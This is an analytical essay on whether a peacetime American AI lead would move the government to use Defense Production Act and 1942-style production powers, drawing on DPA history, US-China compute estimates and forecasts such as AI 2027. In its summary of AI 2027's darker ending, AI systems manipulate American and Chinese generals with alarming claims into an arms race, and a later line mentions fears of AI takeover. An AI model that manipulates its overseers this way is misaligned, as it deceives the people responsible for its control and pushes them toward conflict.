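# Whether a peacetime AI capability lead would trigger wartime production powers

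## What wartime production powers are and what an AI lead would ask of them

Wartime production powers are legal powers that let a government influence or command what private firms make, for whom and in what order. The United States used them most heavily in the Second World War. On January 16, 1942, about six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt created the War Production Board, which directed industrial output and decided who could have scarce materials. Within days, its chairman, Donald Nelson, ordered car makers to stop producing passenger cars and light trucks on February 1, "regardless of existing contracts", according to Press Association's *Halt in Manufacture*, a wire report of January 21. The order included vehicles for the armed forces, because the government expected to meet military demand with new cars it had already had dealers store. *The Auto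 Industry Goes to War*, an article for history teachers, reports that American factories made no more cars until October 1945.

The ban was meant to free the factories. Roosevelt wanted 60,000 aircraft, 45,000 tanks and 20,000 anti-aircraft guns that year, and Nelson presented a study showing that industry could deliver them only by converting existing civilian plants to military work. Victory (1942), the government's bulletin, reported on February 10 that Nelson would spend the next six months on conversion. Typewriter makers were the latest to agree to convert, and they would make guns.

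The main production law in 2026, the Defense Production Act of 1950 (the Act), gives the government much milder powers than it had in 1942. The government can still require a firm to fill its orders before those of other customers, but the Act no longer provides for seizing plants or for general control of prices and wages. The question is whether an AI capability lead would move a government to use powers like those of 1942 in peacetime. A country has such a lead when its AI systems are clearly more capable than its rivals'. Peacetime here means that the country has not been attacked and is not fighting a major war. The purpose would be a military buildout, which is the physical work of turning an advantage into fielded forces.

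### Five grades of power

"Wartime powers" can refer to anything from a compulsory questionnaire to the seizure of a steel mill, and a government that readily issues the questionnaire may never come close to seizing a mill. The powers fall into five grades of increasing severity.

1. Information demands and voluntary agreements. The government makes firms report what they have or do, or lets competitors coordinate under its eye. In 2011 the Obama administration used the Act to make telecommunications companies disclose the foreign-made hardware and software in their networks, with criminal penalties for refusing.
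2. Purchases, loans and subsidies. The government pays for capacity that the market would not build by itself, and a firm can turn the money down. American titanium production grew up this way in the 1950s, on federal capital and interest-free loans.
3. Priority orders. A firm must accept a government-rated contract and fill it ahead of its other customers. Washington did this for vaccine-related contracts during the COVID-19 pandemic.
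4. Allocation and bans on civilian production. The government decides who may have a scarce material, service or facility, and on what conditions. Nelson's order to the car makers belongs here.
5. Plant seizure and control of prices and wages. President Harry Truman imposed price and wage controls during the Korean War.

The biggest difference is between the second grade, subsidies, and the third, priority orders, because a firm can decline a subsidy but has to comply with a priority order. A government's long record of subsidies is therefore poor evidence that it would also ration steel.

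In 1942 the grades also reinforced each other. Roosevelt followed the order that created the Board with another that gave its chairman the president's authority under section 120 of the National Defense Act of 1916. That section let the government place compulsory orders and take over the plant of a manufacturer who refused them. A firm that received a priority order therefore knew that a compulsory order could follow, and that the government could take over its plant if it refused.

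### The Defense Production Act

The Act became law on September 8, 1950, eleven weeks after North Korea invaded the South. Its seven titles together covered all five grades. Truman's administration used the Act to regulate heavy industry, ration scarce industrial materials, and hold down prices and wages.

Four of the Defense Production Act's seven original titles have lapsed. Title II let the president requisition private property, Title IV covered wage and price controls and rationing, Title V dealt with labor disputes, and Title VI authorized controls on real estate credit. Nearly all the powers in the fifth grade lapsed with them. One that remains is Title I's ban on hoarding designated scarce goods or reselling them above prevailing market prices.

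The three surviving titles, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them, correspond fairly closely to the other four grades. Title I covers the third and fourth, with powers over priorities and allocations. Title III covers the second, with loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand the supply of goods needed for national defense. Title VII contains the definitions, the voluntary agreements, the power to gather information and an expiry clause. Congress has renewed the Act more than fifty times, and as of August 2026 most of its authorities were due to expire on September 30, 2026. Each power has its own conditions, usually a signed presidential finding.

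Title I works through ratings. A Pentagon contract can be rated DO or DX, and all other orders are unrated. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated ones. DX orders are scarce because the secretary of defense must approve the use of that rating. Suppose a factory that makes electrical transformers has promised its next batch to a data center. If the Army then places a DO order that the factory can fill on time only from that batch, the data center waits. If a missile program places a DX order for the same units, the Army waits too. The factory passes the rating on to its suppliers, so the maker of its copper wire has to rearrange deliveries as well. The firm keeps its property and its customers still pay, but it loses the right to decide whom it serves first.

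Title III funding has been modest by the standards of the AI industry. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of US economic output, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is roughly fifty times as much in one year, without any government order.

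### Where production powers would bite

An AI lead is a lead in software, and a company can copy a trained model to any data center with suitable chips in hours. Turning that lead into fielded forces takes many more steps. For a drone, engineers must design it, a manufacturer must equip a factory, buy motors, chips, explosives and electricity, and build it in quantity, and soldiers must learn to use it. Better AI may greatly shorten the design work and slightly shorten some of the other steps. Production powers act on the factory and its supplies, so they are worth the political damage only if manufacturing is the slow stage and federal orders can speed it up.

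Either condition can fail. Some uses of a lead, such as hacking, need almost no new hardware. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported a British and American test in which Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent. A government that wanted to exploit such a gap would need access to the models and to existing data centers, so it would have no reason to halt car production.

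A priority order changes which customers a factory serves first, but doesn't increase how much it can make. If transformers are sold out for two years, a priority order for a drone plant takes them from another buyer. Converting civilian factories does add military capacity, but slowly. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, car executives in 1940 knew that modern military trucks and tanks were nothing like civilian models and that retooling would mean months of lost production, though many Americans expected the switch to be as easy as it had been in the First World War. Chip production is even harder to speed up, because most advanced chips come from Taiwan, where an American priority order does not bind factories.

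The Carnegie Endowment calls private spending on AI one of the largest peacetime industrial mobilizations in history, and it shows how much firms will build for profit. But the money buys data centers, which don't convert into munitions lines. The buildout also uses grid capacity and electrical equipment that new weapons plants would need. If there is a peacetime case for the third and fourth grades, it seems most likely to arise when the two buildouts compete for the same transformers and the government prefers one of them.

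### Lead, threatened lead and lag

Talk of an "AI race" runs together three situations that give a government quite different reasons to act.

If a country only holds a lead, its reason to mobilize is to use the advantage before it fades and build forces that may outlast it. This is a weak justification for compulsion, because nothing bad has happened and the government would have to ask firms and voters for sacrifices while telling them that the country is ahead.

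A country may instead hold a lead and fear losing it. It can then point to a threat, though only a predicted one. Because it would be protecting the lead itself, it would probably seek more chips, more electricity and tighter export controls before tanks. It could well use production powers, but mostly to build AI infrastructure rather than to expand its military.

A country may also discover that it is behind, and shocks of that kind have moved governments before. The usual American example is Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Sputnik is a weak guide to what a government does when it knows it is ahead, and anyone who cites it to argue for a buildout by the leading country has to explain why the same pressure would arise.

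An American lead in AI would mean that China is behind. If falling behind prompts governments to mobilize, Beijing has the stronger motive to do so first. Washington might then be responding more to Chinese factories than to its own AI models.

### The American lead in late 2026

Most recent estimates put the US lead in AI models at four to nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a Hoover Institution essay from November 2026, Dan Wang put the US labs' lead at six to nine months. Later that month, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave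 nine months as the upper end and linked the Chinese models' slippage to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

The dissenting figure comes from Chinese state media. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance difference at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. This need not contradict the other figures. When the best models all score high on a test, a few points can separate systems released half a year apart. A small average difference can also hide a large one in a particular skill, as the hacking results from July suggest, and that skill may matter more for military purposes than the average.

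The gap in computing capacity is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units on satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were inside. They estimated that the site's capacity was equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and even the top of the interval would be only about 13 percent. The table compares Epoch AI's running records of the two sites, *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*.

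| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Projected capacity | 141,000 (early 2028) | 1,824,000 (early 2027) |

Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 percent of its computing capacity. Because of its chips, it gets about two-fifths as much computing capacity from each megawatt. Epoch AI expects one more building to start up around December 22, 2026, which would bring the site to 104,000.

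The gap between the two countries is probably smaller than the gap between the two sites. Wang puts US computing capacity at roughly seven times China's, while the ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger is fourteen. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. But that figure compares two companies, and Nvidia sells to the whole world while China also has chips from other makers.

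China is strong in electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, argue that its vast program of power construction could help it narrow the gap, and the Carnegie Endowment lists grid capacity among the constraints that make the American lead fragile. The other difficulty is construction time. Epoch AI estimates that the earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the first work on the shell to full operation, even though China is known for building fast. A weapons plant is a different kind of project and may take more or less time. But if it takes anything like that long, a seven-month lead in models would run out well before the first new factory opened, unless the leader kept renewing its lead or the government found a way to speed up construction.

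## The case that an AI lead would be enough

AI leads are short compared with the time factories need to increase production, but people who expect very fast AI progress think this mismatch will shrink. They expect AI systems to take over AI research, turning a lead of a few months into a large military advantage, and then to speed up the factories as well. A government that believed them would have a reason to order production while its country was still ahead and at peace.

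### AI 2027 and the data center plan

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this view, in a month-by-month forecast told as a story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research, and by August 2027 it is two months ahead of a Chinese company, DeepCent. OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and DeepCent has 10 percent. The White House tightens export controls on chips, wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and draws up plans in case the American lead is threatened. Under one of these plans, it would use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share to 50 percent.

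The officials in the story are therefore preparing for the loss of a lead and want computing capacity to keep their research ahead. In a footnote, the authors concede that the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted, and add that the government might buy the executives off.

This happens in one of the story's two endings. OpenBrain has slowed down to fix a safety problem, and DeepCent is catching up. The president negotiates with the leaders of the five trailing companies, then uses the Act to shut down their most advanced projects and sell most of their computing capacity to OpenBrain. The leaders file no lawsuits, accept token payments and get a share in running the merged project. This differs greatly from Donald Nelson's order to the car makers in 1942, because the government uses its compulsory powers only after the companies'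 leaders have agreed.

Both endings of "AI 2027" also include an enormous military buildout, but the Act plays no part in it. In the darker ending, OpenBrain's AI persuades American generals in 2028 that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones with few regulations, Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In the other ending, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion and buys car plants. American plants make about a million cars a month, and "AI 2027" estimates that converting a tenth of them might yield 100,000 robots a month. The owners expect huge profits and are eager to take part. The closest the buildout comes to a priority order is that the Pentagon gets the first robots.

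Kokotajlo and colleagues compare all this with the conversion of factories in the Second World War. They imagine it happening about five times as fast, because a million superintelligent systems would manage it. They call this a reasonable guess but say they are very uncertain. The comparison covers the physical work but leaves out the compulsion, since OpenBrain outbids car buyers instead of relying on a ban on car production like the one Nelson used to free the plants.

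The authors have since changed their dates several times. In a November 2025 note, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the story's pace, and later raised this to 75 percent. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 percent but lowered the probability of very fast takeoffs.

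In November, METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's contribution to this speedup was five months ahead of the story. They now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will have AI it would choose over a team of the best human AI researchers.

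The AI Futures Project, which wrote the best-known story of a robot arms race, wants governments to prevent one. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and to limit robot production.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

An earlier prediction gave the state a larger role. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He thought it insane to expect Washington to let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence, and pointed to the atomic bomb. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) highlighted his claim that superintelligence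 would be the country's "most important national defense project", and noted that he was an investor in AI.

Aschenbrenner's yardstick was spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. At their peak, each cost 0.4 percent of US economic output, or about $100 billion a year today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. US technology companies are already spending about five times that share on computing clusters. A government project in 2027 would therefore matter more for its control over secrets, staff and chips than for its budget.

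The prediction's deadline is still a year or two away. A congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI in 2024, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes growing calls for government involvement. In the fall of 2026, President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, report that it has 120 days to recommend what the federal government's role should be. The force is a committee and may recommend very little. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, accepts that AI will be essential to military competition but denies that a state takeover follows. Its logic seems right, because a government can depend on a technology and still buy it from private firms, as it does with fighter aircraft.

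Aschenbrenner's supporters have a good explanation for why a few months' lead in software should alarm a defense ministry. OpenAI's *International Security* considers a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes research on detecting objects under water ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made a century's progress at the earlier pace, and the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have been deployed. The class is useful as a nuclear deterrent only while it is hard to find. A country with a lead in AI could be the first to find its rival's submarines if it also built enough sensors, and its government might want factories quickly to gain that kind of advantage.

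### The industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages that would follow the automation of intellectual work and could extend a lead in software to manufacturing.

In the opening stage, AI directs human workers. Workers wear phones or other sensors, and an AI watches what they do, tells them how to do it better and coordinates the whole site. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make individual workers about twice as productive and companies about three times as productive. People who lose office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these figures gives a factor of twelve, which they round to ten.

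The next stage is factories where robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that, with today's machines and plentiful AI labor, the stock might double in about a year.

By one estimate, which compares the yearly output of American manufacturing with the value of its buildings and machines, the sector could reproduce that capital in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

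The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But a doubling every five months would require building new factories in weeks, and they now take one to two years. Allowing for construction time lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labor shortens it to about one year.

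Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In the last stage, very small machines would build things, and the doubling time might fall to days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base this limit on animals such as fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks.

A head start matters to a government because it compounds. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, one of them seven months behind. The leader has 1.5 times as many robots at any given moment if the number doubles every year, and more than thirty times as many if it doubles every six weeks. A government that expects the faster growth has a strong reason to start early, even if that requires compulsion.

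Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. The factor of three for companies looks especially doubtful. It comes from the gap between top firms and average ones, and AI could close that gap only where it reflects better organization, because AI could not quickly give every firm the best machines and sites. The tenfold gain also does not include the extra steel, motors and explosives that ten times the output would require.

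### Lead time against factory time

An example shows when compulsion would help. Suppose a government discovers that its AI can design a far better drone than any rival's can, and it starts converting a civilian plant the same day. Its lead lasts until a rival's models catch up. Suppose also that priority orders move the plant to the front of the line for tools and parts, cutting the conversion time by a quarter, a figure chosen for illustration.

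The table gives the months of production before the lead ends, first without priority orders and then with them. A negative number means the lead ends that many months before the plant opens.

| Length of lead | 12-month conversion (9 with orders) | 24-month conversion (18 with orders) | 36-month conversion (27 with orders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | −5 / −2 | −17 / −11 | −29 / −20 |
| 12 months | 0 / 3 | −12 / −6 | −24 / −15 |
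| 24 months | 12 / 15 | 0 / 6 | −12 / −3 |

In six of the nine cases, the lead expires before the plant opens, whatever the government does. In one, the plant opens in time even without priority orders, which would give it three more months of operation before the lead expires. Priority orders determine whether the plant opens in time only when the lead is longer than the shortened conversion but no longer than the full one. For a two-year conversion, that means a lead of between 18 and 24 months.

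Even then, the government has to act at once. If it waits six months for better evidence, the plant opens in month 24 and the whole gain from the orders is lost. This is the best argument for early compulsion, but it applies only to a narrow range of leads. With gaps as short as those measured since 2023, a two-year conversion always finishes too late.

The test is too strict in one respect, because the rival needs factories too. If it can't start converting them until its models catch up in month 7, and conversion also takes 24 months, its plant opens in month 31. The American plant opens in month 24 without priority orders and in month 18 with them. On these assumptions, a short lead is worth having, and priority orders nearly double the head start, from seven months to thirteen. But this assumes the rival waits for the better design before converting its factories, and it has good reason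 to start sooner with the design it already has. It might also steal the better design. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI researcher built in the near future, and maybe the model itself.

If AI management made a two-year conversion five times as fast, as in *AI 2027*, the plant would open in about five months, within a seven-month lead. Priority orders that cut that time by a quarter would save only about one more month. They could save a much larger share if there were a shortage that good management couldn't fix, for example if the plant had everything it needed except a transformer.

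The leader may also keep advancing, so that its rival stays seven months behind for years. The leader would then have time to build factories, but it could not cite an imminent loss of its lead to justify telling firms what to produce.

### A rival with a freer hand

One argument is that an authoritarian rival might force democracies to follow it by building early, since its government can direct factories without asking shareholders or voters. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian regimes could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. In a version of this in *AI 2027*, China's leader starts to nationalize AI research in mid-2026 because China is behind, and a year later centralization is the country's only advantage.

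The timing example supports the argument to some extent. If a rival seven months behind could convert a plant in 12 months, its plant would open in month 19. An American plant on a 24-month schedule would open five months after that. With priority orders, the American plant would open one month before the rival's, so in this example compulsion determines which country has the weapons first.

China has a large industrial advantage. Its factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the United States, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. Chinese firms also had close to 90 percent of the market for humanoid robots in 2025. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, while the Pentagon plans to raise military drone production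 to 300,000 by 2027. The drone figures aren't quite comparable, since the Chinese one appears to include civilian drones, but civilian drone makers are the easiest to convert to military production.

Ferguson makes the political argument too. He says military power will depend on drone factories, AI, training data and, perhaps most important, the ability to use them despite resistance from entrenched interests. He thinks China has fewer legacy constraints and is the most obvious beneficiary.

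Most of this evidence, however, is about capacity China already has. It built its drone and robot industries over years of selling to civilian customers, and an American priority order can't create their equivalent in a few months. The two-year construction time at Horinger also doesn't suggest that fewer constraints lead to faster building.

If Washington mobilized in response to new Chinese weapons plants, it might do the same even if the two countries' AI were equal. The American lead would matter only indirectly, by frightening Beijing into building first. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, each side arms because its own AI warns of the other's weapons, whether or not the warnings are true. This is probably the most plausible way for an AI lead to cause a peacetime buildout, but it depends on how the country that is behind reacts.

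### What officials would have to believe

Officials would first have to take the forecasts seriously, and there are signs that some do. Vice President Vance has read *AI 2027*, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In January 2026 the secretary of defense signed a memorandum that treats "the AI arms race" as a settled fact. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning, so the numbers come from firms that profit from the race. The memo's sentence on the arms race is about replacing components as fast as commercial firms do, which requires better purchasing. The Pentagon did threaten to use the Act against Anthropic in 2026, but a dispute with one AI company is much smaller than converting an industry.

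Believing the forecasts doesn't necessarily lead to mobilization. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano wants a pause, as do Lifland and colleagues, who would like an international agreement to follow it. Some of the people most convinced that time is short want governments to slow down, and a president who took their forecasts seriously would also hear that advice. Mowshowitz also finds many skeptics.

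Officials would also need to know fairly exactly how long the window will stay open. In the example, six months separate a lead that is too short for priority orders to help from one that doesn't need them. The forecasts are much less precise than that. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved over three months from late 2029 to mid 2028, a shift as long as many factory conversions.

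Finally, they would have to think that markets are too slow. Some people in Washington already think so about data centers. In 2025 the Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* urged the government to use Title I, along with Title III, to speed up production of critical data center components. That would mean priority orders in peacetime, though for AI infrastructure rather than weapons. The orders would address only part of the problem. *America's Superintelligence Project* points out that American data centers rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components, and Title I doesn't bind those manufacturers.

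The belief that an AI lead would be enough to trigger the Act is harder to justify for weapons plants. In *AI 2027*, the car makers are glad to work with OpenBrain, which can pay for the factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares. A president who accepted every forecast in the story could therefore choose not to use the Act. Compulsion would become attractive if the owners refused to sell, or if scarce equipment could not be bought in time.

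## The case that it would take an attack, and the case that money would do instead

On two other views, the government would not use its strongest production powers in response to an AI lead. The first is that a democracy accepts government command of its factories only after an attack, so a president who tried to ration steel in peacetime to supply drone plants would fail. The second is that the president would have no reason to try, because firms will build almost anything for a good enough contract. Both could be right, but if contracts are enough, the claim about what voters would accept will go untested.

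### Why it might take an attack

*What It Takes to Mobilize for War* (Harrison, 2026) compares political will to a throttle that determines when and how hard a country mobilizes. Citing earlier research, Harrison writes that the public will bear steep sacrifices for a threat it sees as existential but may resist even modest ones for a threat that seems optional. A government would struggle to present its own country's AI lead as a threat to national survival.

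The spending record fits the claim that only an attack would trigger wartime production powers. Harrison counts just four periods in which the United States spent more than a tenth of its GDP on defense, and all were major wars: the Civil War (13 percent), the First World War (16 percent), the Second (43 percent) and the Korean War (14 percent). The claim is more defensible if it means that somebody has to start a war Americans expect to fight in. The record doesn't support a stricter version in which an enemy has to strike the United States itself, since no foreign army had attacked American territory in 1917 or 1950, and Truman still imposed price and wage controls during the Korean War.

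Companies have their own reasons to resist. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defense think tank, explains why car makers were slow to take up weapons work. Their sales had almost doubled, from 2 million cars in 1938 to 3.8 million in 1941. Defense contracts required tools, factories and training that would be of little use once the war ended, and no federal agency could override the companies' financial interests in peacetime. Wanek writes that the problem of authority was "ultimately resolved when the United States entered the war". By July 1942, about 95 percent of the industry was working on defense.

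A maker of transformers or electric motors in 2026 would have similar reasons to hesitate. Data center developers are excellent customers, and a weapons program that exists because of a temporary AI lead might end when the lead does.

An attack also settles arguments about facts, which AI forecasts rarely do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise at RAND, a research organization, in which participants advised the president during an AI crisis. They first heard from US intelligence that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for direct government support. There had been no attack, and the participants had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true.

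Even if a claim were true, people could still dispute what the technology is worth. According to one view in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, AGI would be a general-purpose technology, valuable in many fields, and its mere existence would not give anyone a decisive advantage. A president who wanted to persuade the public otherwise would face a dilemma that Harrison describes. Leaders need to show evidence of a threat without exposing their sources, and if the evidence turns out to be wrong, they may lose the public's trust for good. For an AI lead, some of that evidence would also be private companies' trade secrets.

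The last reason is the history of mobilization planning. The War Department drafted four plans for industrial mobilization between 1930 and 1939, and according to Wanek all four assumed that mobilization would begin with a declaration of war. Military planners wanted a law that would let the plans take effect in a national emergency, but Congress never passed one. Roosevelt rejected the final plan in 1939, partly because imposing extensive controls in peacetime would have been politically damaging. *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, adds that planners between the wars lacked the resources to carry out their plans. Planning later lapsed altogether. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Late, Great Arsenal of Democracy* reported in 1995 that Washington had no mobilization program and no intention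 of planning one.

However, "shelved" is too strong a word for the work of the 1930s. In *Arsenal of Democracy*, another CSBA study, Hacker (2025) agrees that Roosevelt sidelined the plans but considers the effort behind them instrumental. Planners had identified scarce materials and bottlenecks, and the military had placed small trial orders that taught firms how to make weapons. Peacetime planning can therefore save months of work later, even if the plan itself fails as a blueprint for running the economy.

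### How much of this the historians believe

These sources contain evidence for the claim that only an attack would trigger wartime production powers, though none makes that claim outright. Several also contain evidence against it.

The historian Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016) is about who deserves credit for American production in the Second World War. He is the source most likely to be misread, because he describes business and government as "reluctant, contentious, and even bitter partners", which could suggest that firms would be even more reluctant in peacetime. In UNC Charlotte's *Historian's work focuses on World War II and the power of mobilization* (2016), he objects to two familiar stories, one celebrating entrepreneurs and the other accusing them of profiteering, because both leave out the government and the military. He also thinks the experience holds lessons for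 climate change and health care, where there is no enemy.

The economist Thomas Duncan, who comes closest to stating the claim, objected to that conclusion in a review of Wilson's book. Duncan (2017) argues that total war gives an economy a "singular focus", producing weapons in great abundance, while a peacetime economy has to serve many conflicting wants. This is a good objection to a wartime approach to health care, but it has less force against a military buildout, which also aims to produce weapons. The conflicting wants would remain, however, and without a war, car buyers and data center owners would have a better case for being served first.

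The strongest evidence against the claim that it would take an attack comes from defense analysts. Cancian and colleagues conclude that by the time of Pearl Harbor the United States was already "mobilizing as fast as it could", and Hacker finds that most of the new munitions plants were built and running before the country entered the war. Wanek records that the government had also ordered car makers to cut production by 43 percent starting in August 1941, so a compulsory limit on a civilian product began four months before the attack.

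Hacker also warns planners against assuming that an emergency will remove political obstacles, since domestic politics continued to obstruct production after Pearl Harbor. It therefore seems that a government can use some compulsion without an attack, but not unlimited compulsion even after one. The argument that it would take an attack still holds in a narrower form, because the orders of 1941 came while Germany and Japan were conquering their neighbors, and an AI lead by itself involves no conquest.

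The RAND exercise complicates even this narrower claim. According to Predd and colleagues, participants who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. So some people were ready to go further because of a forecast. But they were playing a game and did not have to face voters or sue anyone. The scenario also began with a Chinese sprint, so it tests the fear of losing a lead and offers little evidence about how a government would act if it felt secure in one.

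### Why money might be enough

Most of the car makers' objections to weapons work were about risk and profit, which a government can address with money. The US government did so before it entered the war. As Duncan recounts from Wilson's book, it financed new plants and leased them to private contractors, so companies did not have to invest their own capital in factories that peace might make worthless. It also used contracts that covered a firm's costs and added a fixed fee, so unexpected expenses did not reduce the profit. Industry expanded massively on these terms despite its misgivings.

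*Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, by Benson Pham, a recent political science graduate, applies this history to AI. It appeared in the Hamiltonian Journal, which belongs to the Alexander Hamilton Society, a foreign policy organization. Pham points out that Roosevelt's administration paid for plants and guaranteed purchases but left firms in control of their operations, rather than nationalizing Detroit's factories or sending the Army to seize General Motors. He wants a National AGI Consortium along similar lines, with a private-sector majority on its board, matching funds from its members and a congressional vote every five years on whether to continue it. The consortium would coordinate energy permits, grid connections and access to computing, and fund research that no single firm has enough reason to pay for.

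His best example is SEMATECH, a voluntary consortium of fourteen American chip makers founded in peacetime, after Japanese firms had taken much of the semiconductor market in the 1980s. The companies set the research agenda and paid half of the $200 million annual budget, and the Pentagon paid the other half. Over the life of the partnership, each side contributed a little under $900 million. By the early 1990s the American industry was back in the lead, which Pham credits to SEMATECH. In 1994 SEMATECH's board voted to stop taking federal money after fiscal year 1996.

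Pham doubts that markets could manage AI alone. He cites estimates that OpenAI will spend $115 billion between 2024 and 2029 and that the world's AI data centers will require $5.2 trillion by 2030. The $5.2 trillion is less daunting now, because America's biggest technology companies would spend that much by themselves in under eight years at their 2026 rate of about $670 billion a year. Private capital has become a substitute for state direction in this part of the buildout, since the companies are building data centers faster than any plausible federal program would.

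His point about the electricity grid is stronger. New data centers in some places wait as long as seven years for a connection, and a company can't shorten that wait by spending more on chips. A government can help by changing the rules for permits and connections, without directing what factories make. Predd and colleagues report that participants in the RAND exercise often favored looser energy regulation, as well as capital investment. This is probably the best available evidence that officials facing an AI race would use money and permits first.

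The historical half of Pham's argument is weaker because it leaves out the government's compulsory orders. He presents the War Production Board as a model of partnership, but the Board also ordered carmakers to stop producing cars. Duncan notes that federal officials also seized some companies during the war, including for underperformance. A firm that signs a generous contract while the government can take over its plant may be responding to the money, the threat or both, so the wartime record can't show that the same contracts would have worked without the threat. The plants financed in 1940 are better evidence because the government had much less power then to punish a refusal.

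The same ambiguity could arise with AI. The 2025 report *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* raises the possibility that the president could use the Act to compel companies to accept contracts. The project might then look like a partnership from outside even if the companies had no real choice.

### Who would buy the missiles

Private investors fund projects whose output will sell. A data center can find customers as soon as it opens, and SEMATECH's members sold chips to the whole computer industry. A missile plant has only one domestic customer, the government, and needs its permission to sell abroad.

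Investors do put money into weapons. Harrison describes a new generation of defense companies, among them Anduril, Palantir and SpaceX, that use private capital to develop products before the Pentagon asks for them. But designing a weapon is far cheaper than building enough factories for a long war. Wanek thinks relying on venture capital to fund the factories would take "unprecedented and ahistorical private investment", along with much larger peacetime orders to keep the new companies in business.

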